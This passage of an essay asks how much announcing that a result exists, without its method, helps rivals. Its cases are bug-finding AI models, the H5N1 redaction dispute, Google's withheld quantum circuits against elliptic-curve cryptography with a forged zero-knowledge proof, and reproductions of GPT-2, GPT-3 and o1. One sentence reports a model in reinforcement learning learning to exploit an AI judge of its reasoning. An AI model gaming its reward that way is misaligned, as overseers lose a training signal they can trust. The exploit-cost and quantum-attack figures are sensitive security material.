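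If those rates held for a whole program, the models would be nearly useless for searching it. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, the small blocks that programmers divide code into, and one of them is flawed. A model that always flags the flawed function but also flags two thirds of the others would flag about 6,667. A flag multiplies the odds that a function is flawed by only 1.5, which is worth about 0.6 bits of information. Someone who gives the model the right function supplies 13.3 bits. The rates come from only eighteen cases, and false alarms may be rarer in ordinary code, but they would have to be far rarer before the model could find the flaw without being given the right function.

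*Needles and haystacks*, by another security company, Semgrep, measured part of the difference. Qwen 3.6-plus, the best of the freely available models, identified the problem in seven of eight attempts when it saw only the relevant function, but found the right function in only one of eight when it had to examine the whole file. A file is a tiny part of an operating system. Someone who hears only that FreeBSD has a serious flaw knows neither the function nor the file, so we can't infer from AISLE's result how much that person has gained.

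AISLE's test is relevant to patches because anyone can see which lines changed once a developer publishes a repair. An attacker is then in much the same position as the models in the test. If small models can recognise a flaw from the right piece of code, a patch makes it easier to attack everyone who hasn't installed it. Kaminsky faced this problem in 2008, when he said that "all patches can be reverse engineered", and exploiting a patch now takes less skill.

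AISLE later answered part of the criticism in *System Over Model*, for which it built a scanner around such models and tested it on both flawed and patched code. This is a better test, because a good scanner must also avoid flagging code that has nothing wrong with it. But AISLE and Semgrep both sell security, so both have a commercial interest in what people conclude about Anthropic's model.

### Conclusions without methods

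In biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the American government, once recommended announcing a result and withholding the method. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had separately made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it had died. The teams submitted their papers to Science and Nature, and the government asked the NSABB to review them.

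The board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The US government made this advice public in a press statement of 20 December 2011, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). It also named the virus, said that laboratory experiments had made it spread more easily between mammals, and said that the papers described some of the genetic changes involved. The government had therefore disclosed that the result existed, and something about the approach, while the journals were still deciding what to print.

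In January 2012, board members explained that until these experiments, nobody had been certain that H5N1 could ever acquire the ability to spread between mammals. Now that people knew, governments could prepare for such a virus to emerge naturally. The board agreed unanimously that publishing the experimental details would add more risk than benefit, because they might help some person, organisation or government to make a similar virus. On this view, it was safe to share the knowledge that such a virus was feasible, but dangerous to share the method. Wiener would have said that the knowledge of feasibility was the more dangerous of the two.

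Kawaoka argued that leaving out the methods would protect very little. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison news release, he wrote in *Nature* that enough information was already public for someone to make a transmissible virus, and that making scientists apply individually for the details would delay work against a pandemic. He wanted his paper published, but some participants at a February meeting of 22 experts at the World Health Organization (WHO) made a similar point. They said that a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out what was missing, because the teams had used well-known methods. The claim is plausible, since two teams had already obtained such results before there was any announcement to help them.

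The claim is also about experts, whereas the board had worried about a wider group, including people who might follow instructions but could not have written them. For those people, a missing method is a real obstacle. The participants may have underestimated that obstacle because they had read both the full and the shortened versions of the papers, and a gap looks easy to fill once you have seen what belongs in it. Outside experts who had read only the shortened versions would have been better judges.

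Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who thought the experiments should never have taken place, said in Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that restricting the papers would gain little because many flu researchers had already seen them.

The WHO meeting's main concern was how to get the withheld details to the people who needed them. Health laboratories wanted to know which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses, and they could not learn that from the news that a dangerous form was possible. In 2008 an administrator could install Kaminsky's patch without knowing how the attack worked, but a laboratory watching for these changes needed the data that the board wanted to withhold. The participants concluded that nobody could set up a secure system for sharing the data quickly enough, and most of them favoured full publication. CIDRAP's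 *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reports that the exceptions were Paul Keim, the board's chairman, and Anthony Fauci, a senior American health official.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers, and changed its advice. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The majority thought the papers were less dangerous than they first appeared, because the viruses described did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the data were "not immediately enabling". New evidence about how the virus was changing in the wild also made the details look more useful for surveillance, and the majority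 feared that withholding them would damage cooperation with other countries.

The six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper disagreed with the majority on the central factual question. To them, his viruses seemed as harmful as the natural strain they came from. They thought the paper would soon help someone misuse the work, and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the data in the near term.

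Ken Berns, a board member, was blunter in *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). He said the members had "found out they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency was willing to run one.

None of these reasons means that the majority accepted Wiener's argument. It did not conclude that the December news had already given the secret away, and it still wanted Fouchier to leave out any further details that would help someone build a virus that was both lethal and transmissible. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in full on 2 May 2012, so nobody found out how long the shortened versions would have kept the missing details secret.

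## Google's hidden quantum circuits: existence proved, method withheld

In March 2026 Google announced that it had found a way to attack a widely used kind of cryptography with fewer quantum computing resources, but it withheld the method. An outsider worked it out in about two months, without spies or stolen files. He published his work, which others could compare with Google's resource figures. The case is therefore a cleaner test of Wiener's claim than the atomic bomb, although the announcement was not the only help he had.

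### The attack and what it costs

Bitcoin, Ethereum and many other systems rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. An elliptic curve here is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. A user picks a secret 256-bit number k, the private key, and adds together k copies of a standard starting point to get the public key. Shortcuts make this calculation quick, but recovering k from the public key would take an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps, far too many to be feasible. Anyone who could recover k could sign transactions as the owner and take the money, and blockchains usually offer no way to get it back.

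In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could find k quickly. Nobody has built one large enough, so researchers estimate how large it would have to be. They mostly count logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are units of quantum memory that the machine protects against errors, each made of hundreds of physical qubits, and their number largely determines the size of the machine. Toffoli gates are operations that flip one qubit if two others are both 1. Protecting them against errors takes a lot of resources, so their number largely determines how long the attack takes. The attack uses most of its resources on one step, the addition of two points, which it repeats 28 times. A more efficient circuit (a sequence of operations on qubits) for that step reduces the resources needed for the whole attack.

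Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, announced two such circuits. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier designs needed either about 1,100 qubits and more than 100 billion gates, or roughly twice as many qubits and about 200 million gates. The Google team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier figure, could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key, while Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction.

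Shor had shown 32 years earlier that a quantum attack was possible. Google's new claim was about how few computing resources the attack could need, so it disclosed performance figures. That is more than Wiener's argument assumes, so the case can't show what an announcement without those figures would have done.

### A proof about a hidden circuit

Google backed its claim with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. The proof concerns a public program that takes the secret circuit as its input and does four things:

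1. It computes the circuit's hash, a short fingerprint that no one can feasibly match with a different file. Google published the hash, which committed it to one particular circuit.
2. It generates 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own bytes, so that Google could not choose easy ones.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and checks that the points come out correctly added. Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits, but Google's belong to a restricted class, which the team named "kickmix", that they can.
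4. It counts the qubits and gates and fails if either number exceeds a public ceiling.

The proof shows that this program ran successfully on a file with the published hash. The ceilings for a single point addition were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates for one circuit, and 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates for the other. The full attack also looks up points in a table, which adds about 200,000 gates to each addition. At 2.7 + 0.2 million gates each, 28 additions take about 81 million gates, which is within the 90 million that Google announced.

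The attack still works if the circuit gives wrong answers for 1 per cent of inputs. A circuit with a higher error rate would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^-130. The probability has to be that small because each trivial change to a bad circuit would produce a new set of tests, so a cheat could keep making changes until one version passed.

The proof hides the circuit, but Babbush and colleagues admit that the claim it proves reveals two facts about their approach. The circuit does ordinary reversible arithmetic on many values at once, and the attack uses tables to process the key several bits at a time. They argue that neither fact would surprise a specialist, since recent papers on the problem had used both techniques. They also disclosed that the memory needed is about 4.5 times the length of the key.

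### Why Google withheld the circuits

Google's quantum researchers had previously published such work in full, including their attacks on RSA. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) says he found the better way to add points about a year earlier and expected to publish it as usual, but met objections. He thinks a large enough quantum computer is unlikely to be built within a few years, but puts the chance above 10 per cent. Some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. The proof was a compromise that would give defenders the numbers they needed for planning without giving attackers the circuits.

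Babbush and colleagues worried that if they stayed silent, people would overestimate the resources an attack needs and so have a reason to wait. They also worried about publishing figures that nobody could check. A cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone can break it may do damage even if false. Like Kaminsky, the Google team wanted to allow time for repairs, and argued that a weakness this hard to repair justified a long delay. Babbush and Neven (2026) write in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google talked to the US government before publishing, and they urge other research teams to do the same.

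Defenders could act on the announcement without the circuits because they already knew to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Google's own target for the switch is 2029. Defenders could also use the estimated attack time to decide what to protect in the meantime. An attack that took days would mainly threaten coins whose public keys had been visible for a long time. One that takes nine minutes also threatens payments that the network has not yet recorded, so the paper recommends ways to hide those payments until they are recorded. In this respect, defenders were much better placed than the health laboratories in the H5N1 case.

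The ceilings were less useful to them for judging how much further the attack's resource requirements might fall. On 2 April, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, Simon (2026) asked a post-quantum cryptography mailing list how much safety margin remained before 2029, and remarked that Google's paper didn't really discuss it. A specialist with the circuits could at least have looked for ways to reduce those requirements.

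### The forged proof

Wiener's argument works only if rivals believe the announcement. Simon told the list that he usually doubted claims of attacks whose details were withheld, but that this paper had some very reputable names on it. Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, replied that for this type of claim the proof was arguably stronger verification than peer review.

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof claiming a better circuit than Google's, although the circuit could not exist. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how the company's researcher Keegan Ryan found mistakes in Google's program for checking circuits. One mistake let a circuit use Toffoli gates that the program didn't count, and another let it erase qubits in a way that no real quantum circuit can. Ryan's proof certified a point addition with 1,164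 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original verification code accepted it.

Google repaired the program, and in April Babbush and colleagues issued a revised paper with a note about the bug. Their circuits had not changed, and Trail of Bits agreed that the scientific claims were unaffected. But the original proof would have looked just as convincing if Google had had no such circuits. A count of zero gates is absurd, but Ryan could have certified any number, including one that experts would have believed. Until the repair, readers were relying on the authors' reputation, as Simon had suspected he was.

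Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers rather than removing the need for it. Ryan could find the mistakes only because Google had published a well-documented simulator and clear instructions. The repaired version deserves more confidence because someone has tried hard to break it. But the best evidence that such circuits exist came later, when someone built and published his own.

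### Schrottenloher's reconstruction

André Schrottenloher, a cryptography researcher at the French institute Inria in Rennes, submitted his preprint on 1 June, 63 days after Google submitted its paper. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes two circuits for the same curve, with 1,192 and 1,446 qubits. He reports that they use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. Google's published numbers are upper limits, so its actual circuits might be slightly better than this comparison suggests. But Gidney, who knew the actual circuits, agreed that Schrottenloher had improved the gate count a little.

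The main idea came from Google. To add two points, a circuit must divide one 256-bit number by another, in arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. It uses a version of Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly subtracts and halves a pair of numbers. Earlier circuits updated a second pair alongside the first to build up the answer. In October 2025 Tanuj Khattar and colleagues published a way to separate the two updates. The circuit runs the algorithm on the first pair alone, records every decision it makes, and then replays the record on the second pair. This takes less memory, because the first pair shrinks and leaves room for the record. The replay also does a multiplication that earlier circuits did separately.

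Khattar's group had developed this for an unrelated quantum algorithm, but Khattar, Gidney and two others wrote both that paper and the one announcing the attack. Gidney says they knew that anyone could find the secret by reading their earlier papers and putting "two and two together", and that they didn't expect it to last the year. The author list may therefore have been the most useful clue in the announcement. Three days after Google submitted the paper, Marcel Tiepelt wrote in Simon's thread that the results were not so surprising and probably used optimisations like those in a 2025 RSA paper by Gidney. Gidney later named a different paper.

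The published figures also contained clues to the method. Google's two circuits differ by 250 qubits, about the length of one 256-bit number. Schrottenloher's faster circuit also needs about one extra number's worth of memory, which it uses for a kind of addition that takes fewer gates, and he says this is precisely the difference between Google's two versions. Readers could also estimate how many full-length numbers the circuit held at peak memory use from the published requirement of 4.5 times the key length.

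Schrottenloher was also unusually well prepared. He had co-written *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2026), which presented the earlier design with about 1,100 qubits and an enormous number of gates. That design used a compressed version of Shor's algorithm. He notes in his new paper that Babbush and colleagues had said explicitly that they used the standard version. Having just worked on the compressed version, he had good reason to try the standard one. This resembles the case in the search model where a rival has tried one set of ideas and the news points to the rest, except that here the announcement also named the approach.

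Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and wrote that the key ideas were the same. This confirmation was much less valuable than the government's confirmation of Morland's guess, because anyone could download Schrottenloher's code and run it.

### People and AI agents on a public leaderboard

Google's paper also inspired an open contest, ecdsa.fail, to find more efficient circuits for adding points. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), written by organisers and participants, describes the contest. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of Toffoli gates, and lower was better. An automatic checker tested each entry, and successful circuits went into a public repository where others could build on them. More than a hundred people took part, with AI agents that wrote code, ran tests and proposed changes. By 26 July they had cut the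 score from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion.

| Point-addition circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest's starting circuit | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
| Google, fewer qubits | at most 1,175 | at most 2.7 million | 3.17 billion |
| Google, fewer gates | at most 1,425 | at most 2.1 million | 2.99 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 million | 2.85 billion |
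| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 2.70 billion |
| Contest's best on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| The same circuit, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion |

The contest's best score appears to be half of Google's partly because it measures an easier task. One of the two points in the contest is a fixed number that the circuit's user knows in advance, whereas the circuit in the full attack has to look that point up in a table while the key is still in many states at once. Long and colleagues built a version that does this lookup, using about 30 per cent more gates. Its score is still about a third below Google's, although they warn that differences in counting rule out a strict comparison.

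After July, the contest score fell further, to 1.259 billion, and a separate circuit got down to 813 qubits. By mid-October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) had reported an 893-qubit circuit that stayed within Google's limit on gates, and the circuits anyone could download were well ahead of Google's hidden ones.

The contest is strong evidence that people with AI agents can improve a known method quickly and cheaply, but much weaker evidence that they could have found the method from the announcement alone. Its best circuits use the record-and-replay idea from Khattar's paper, and for most of the period participants could also read Schrottenloher's paper and code. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) confirms in its list of contributors that Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, one of the contest's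 organisers, was also an author of Google's paper. He may not have passed anything on, but the contest was not fully independent of Google's team.

Coinlive reported a claim that would be more relevant if it holds up. Sreeram Kannan, the founder of EigenCloud, said two of the other organisers, both young members of his team, had used AI agents to reach about 80 per cent of Google's undisclosed result over a weekend. By this account, one of them, an undergraduate, made existing circuits about twice as good, and an 18-year-old colleague then improved them further with a group of agents. Kannan was launching the contest at the time. It isn't clear what the 80 per cent measures, and the last 20 per cent might have been the hard part.

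AI agents do especially well on tasks like this because a program can score every attempt. Google unintentionally helped with this because, to prove its claim, it had to define success precisely, show that ordinary computers could test such circuits, and publish a simulator. The contest's checker tests circuits of the same kickmix type. Making a claim easy to verify may therefore make it easier for rivals to tell when they are getting closer, even if the proof reveals nothing about the method.

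### Gidney's case for publishing openly

Gidney now thinks Google should have published the circuits. He says he would have expected the secrecy to fail even if the earlier papers had not given the idea away, and he gives three reasons.

He first argues that announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks such an announcement could easily increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. He says the contest was a direct consequence of the paper, which supports his argument. However, a warning that a quantum computer could steal bitcoins in nine minutes would have attracted plenty of attention even if the paper had included the circuits. Withholding them added a puzzle, but nobody can tell how many participants joined the contest because of it.

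Gidney's next reason, which he shares with Wiener, is that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it. He cites Dantzig's homework, which is doubtful support. In this case the news removed little doubt, since Babbush and colleagues repeat the saying that "attacks always get better", and specialists on the mailing list were not astonished. The figures probably mattered more. A researcher whose circuit needed 1,700 qubits and 3 million gates would ordinarily not know whether to keep improving it or stop. Google's upper limits showed that there was still a lot to gain. Gidney adds that the hard part is often knowing to work on a problem at all, but this repeats his point about attention.

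He also warns that publishing the proof invites coercion, because it tells criminals and governments who knows the hidden method. If large quantum computers already existed, he writes, it would be "idiotic" to announce that you alone knew how to carry out attacks with far fewer resources. A discoverer could partly avoid this risk by publishing anonymously, since a proof doesn't depend on the prover's reputation. Anonymity would also have kept readers from knowing whose earlier papers to search for clues to the method. But Ryan's forgery shows why readers might not trust an anonymous proof, and officials rarely reorganise their security because of an anonymous claim.

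Gidney concludes that such proofs have negligible benefits and many drawbacks. He is probably right about this result, because nobody has a machine that could run the circuits, so two months of secrecy protected no one's money. His conclusion doesn't necessarily hold for a method that criminals could use immediately. In that case two months would be a long time, twice the 30 days that Trail of Bits describes as the usual interval between a patch and full details. Trail of Bits also notes that a proof doesn't replace eventually publishing those details, which defenders and other researchers need.

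Google failed to keep the method secret, but it could have announced nothing instead of publishing the method openly. Gidney had the improvement for most of a year before the announcement, and no outsider published a match in that time. He doesn't recommend silence, though, because it would have deprived defenders of the estimates of the resources an attack would require.

### Without the announcement

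Wiener's claim depends on how long Schrottenloher or someone else would have taken if Google had kept quiet, and several facts suggest it would not have been very long. The key idea was already in print, Schrottenloher was working on the problem, and he had competition. A preprint by Han Luo and colleagues on a closely related circuit, mentioned by Trail of Bits, appeared only days after Google's paper, so it must have been nearly finished beforehand. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counts three important papers on the problem from European and Chinese researchers in three months. Jeffrey Burdges, another member of the mailing list, thought there was nothing to protect, because a well-funded attacker could hire people who would eventually reproduce the result.

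The timing suggests that the announcement helped. Khattar's paper was public for about five months before March, and nobody published a circuit that applied its idea to this attack. In those months Schrottenloher and his co-authors finished a paper that took a different approach to the same problem. After the announcement, he found the connection and worked out the details in only two months. This is the nearest thing available to a comparison of the same person before and after the news, but it is a single case, and someone may have been close to the answer in March without having published anything.

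If outsiders would otherwise have needed four months from the end of March, the announcement saved them half the time, as Wiener said. If they would have needed a year, it saved about 83 per cent, and if Schrottenloher would have finished by June anyway, it saved nothing. The evidence doesn't rule out any of these. Even a saving of 83 per cent would be the combined effect of the resource figures, the hints about the approach, the authors' names and the publicity. Very little of it could have come from the news of existence alone, because researchers had known since 1994 that the attack was possible.

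## How fast AI results are reproduced once they are announced

Schrottenloher rebuilt Google's circuits by himself. A rival who hears about a leading AI model has far more left to do, because matching it takes a team, a great deal of training data and often millions of dollars' worth of computing. Rivals have still sometimes caught up within months. In three well-known cases, the AI company OpenAI announced a model and withheld part of it. OpenAI published performance figures and at least the general approach each time, so none of these was an existence-only disclosure.

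### GPT-2: the largest version held back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It wrote unusually fluent paragraphs for its time, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. OpenAI therefore published a paper, some code and smaller versions of the model, but held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). RubbaBoy's *gpt-2*, a modified copy of the code, includes OpenAI's notes from that spring, which list versions with 117 million and 345 million parameters. OpenAI released a version with 774 million in August and the largest in November.

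By then Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University had published their own version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), they pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar published model, and Google gave them free computing.

Doubt that GPT-2 worked can't have been much of an obstacle to reproducing it, since anyone could read the paper and run the smaller versions. The engineering was a bigger obstacle. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, someone else who trained a model of that size complains about confusing error messages and calls Google's documentation a "Kafkaesque nightmare".

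Reproducing a model also gets cheaper over time, whether or not anyone announces anything. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest GPT-2 in that time and at that cost.

### GPT-3 and the value of scale

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI described how it had built the model and gave customers access over the internet, but did not release the weights. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines what happened next, drawing on case studies of nine models and exchanges with about thirty experts. Cottier warns that many of his estimates span a factor of ten.

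DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It didn't publish Gopher for another year, so to outsiders the lag appeared to be nineteen months. The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took about two years and was about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3 on the tests given to both.

According to Cottier, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power before GPT-3, but did not know how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. Their position is about as close as AI comes to that of Wiener's codebreaker. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a 90 per cent interval from one month to eighteen. On that estimate, DeepMind took seven months instead of thirteen, a saving of 46 per cent, which is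 close to Wiener's half. The ends of the interval give savings of 13 and 72 per cent.

However, these laboratories learned more than GPT-3's existence. Cottier couldn't tell whether the speed-up came from inside information, the paper or the excitement that followed it. The insight was also largely a general approach, "build the same kind of model, but larger", which a rich laboratory could follow. DeepMind had also begun before GPT-3 was announced. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, told Cottier that colleagues had started building larger language models soon after he joined in October 2019, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

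GPT-3 allows a rough comparison of rivals' progress before and after an announcement. Cottier thinks that the model finished training in October 2019 and that OpenAI delayed the paper by about four months, partly to keep a powerful model from spreading. As far as anyone knows, no rival matched GPT-3 in the seven months before the paper, and DeepMind surpassed it in the seven months after. But DeepMind did some of its preparation in the earlier seven months, so the announcement can explain only part of the difference.

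For everyone else, the main obstacle was computing power, followed by expertise. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most helpful factor, ahead of donated computing and free software for training large models. Publicity both draws attention to a result and persuades people that it is feasible, and his ranking can't separate the two effects. Published details seem to have mattered less. He estimates that knowing every setting OpenAI used in training would save about 8 per cent of the computing cost of a copy.

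### EleutherAI's version of Wiener's argument

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online group of people who wanted to build an open replica of GPT-3. In explaining its plan to release a large model, EleutherAI claimed that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment the paper appeared, adding, "The only secret was that it was possible." Well-funded groups could pay for a copy, and OpenAI had estimated its own lead at about six months at best. Keeping the weights secret would therefore mostly hinder people with little money, including safety researchers who need the weights to study how such models work. Connor Leahy, a co-founder, told VentureBeat that the spread of such models would not be "meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not".

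The argument does not separate revealing that a result is possible from revealing how to achieve it. By EleutherAI's own account, the paper showed how simple such a model was to build, so it revealed something about the method as well as the feasibility. The group also wrote that if volunteers with donated computing could build one, "just about anyone can", but its own experience counts against this. The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free* reported that EleutherAI was aiming for 175 billion parameters and might finish as early as August 2021. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in early 2022 with 20 billion. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that in GPT-3's first two years, every publicly known model of its class came from a well-funded company, sometimes with academic or state partners.

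EleutherAI had stronger evidence for its claim about well-funded followers, several of whom had announced large models by the time it wrote. It also said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what such a system might be capable of.

### How DeepSeek followed o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI published test scores and said that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. It reported that o1 did better with more training and more time to reason. It withheld the details of the training method and the data, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

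The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, along with its weights and a paper. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of machine-learning tasks, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though it had not fully caught up. An open model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, had taken more than a year to appear.

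*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple procedure. The company started from its own language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and earned a reward for a correct result and for putting its reasoning in the right format. The training algorithm, GRPO, then scored each answer against the others in its group:

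A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, the rest earn 0, and all have the right format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones. Without human examples of reasoning at this stage, the model's accuracy on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its answers grew much longer. This model sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training to make R1.

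At least four things could explain why this took only four months.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of o1 showed that the effort would pay off | R1 came soon after o1, and DeepSeek already had most of what it needed | Whether DeepSeek had doubted it |
| Parallel work was already under way | DeepSeek's researchers had published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1 | When the company began training reasoning models at scale |
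| OpenAI had published clues | It named reinforcement learning and reported gains from longer thinking | How much DeepSeek relied on this, since OpenAI didn't say what to reward or how |
| DeepSeek trained on other models' outputs | OpenAI told reporters in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this | How much it could have helped, since o1's full reasoning was hidden |

These explanations are compatible, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. Parallel work must explain much of it, because DeepSeek had its own algorithm before o1 appeared. Copied outputs could have improved the base model or the later examples, but they don't explain the reinforcement learning well, because it needed only problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek also had to find some things out for itself. For example, it observed that a model in large-scale training learns to exploit a second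 AI model that judges its reasoning, so it avoided using one. The news about o1 probably helped most by giving DeepSeek a reason to spend heavily on an approach it already had, much as GPT-3 had done for DeepMind.

### How far behind open models are now

R1 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its parameters. Researchers now regularly measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service.

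| Published | What was compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI's cyber tests, on two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI's test on photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
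| October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six when the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's. The true gap may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models. The two newest figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research. They cover particular skills, so they don't show that the general gap has grown since May.

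*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that on 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in a simulated attack on a company network it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been the leading model. The headline range of four to seven months therefore understates how far behind V4-Pro is. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

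AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open models would match the large jumps two closed models had made in April 2026. Later evidence suggests they did not do so quickly. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes also tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, and The Decoder reported that it led the open models but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggested in its headline that distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, might explain why.

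AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and the consequences can be serious when it runs out. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

None of these figures shows how much time an announcement saved, because each lag gives T₁ in the earlier formula but not T₀. Followers can shorten the lag by reading papers, hiring people from the leader, buying better chips and training on the leader's outputs. The lag also depends on when the leader chooses to publish. News that the next model is better than the last surprises almost nobody, so it carries little information about feasibility.

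### Compute, data and skill

A follower who knows that a result is possible still has to pay for computing. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial runs, and that Meta spent $6 million on OPT-175B two years later. Better chips account for part of the saving.

Skill can partly replace money. Cottier thought that only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware to copy GPT-3 on a computing budget of about $2 million, because that budget allowed so few mistakes. With about $10 million, a team of about four with two years' combined experience of training large models, some of it tacit knowledge, might manage it. AI agents could test many quantum circuits cheaply, but a full-scale attempt at training a large model can cost millions of dollars.

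Data was a smaller obstacle to reproducing GPT-3. Cottier puts the cost of collecting the raw text at about $660,000, but he estimates that the lack of a ready dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by about four weeks. The lack of free training code delayed EleutherAI by another two months, but delayed Meta, with its larger staff, by only two weeks.

The R1 method needs problems with checkable answers and a base model that already solves some of them. If all 16 answers the model gives to a question earn the same reward, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. By Epoch AI's estimate, training DeepSeek's base model took 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly ten times as many as training GPT-3. A company that had guessed the whole method from the o1 announcement would still have needed such a model.

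Once somebody publishes a model's weights, people need much less money and skill to use it than to train one like it. In 2022 Cottier estimated that generating 150 million words with BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, took a day and cost $240. He thought hundreds to thousands of people had the money and skill to run such a model themselves, and very few of them could have trained one.

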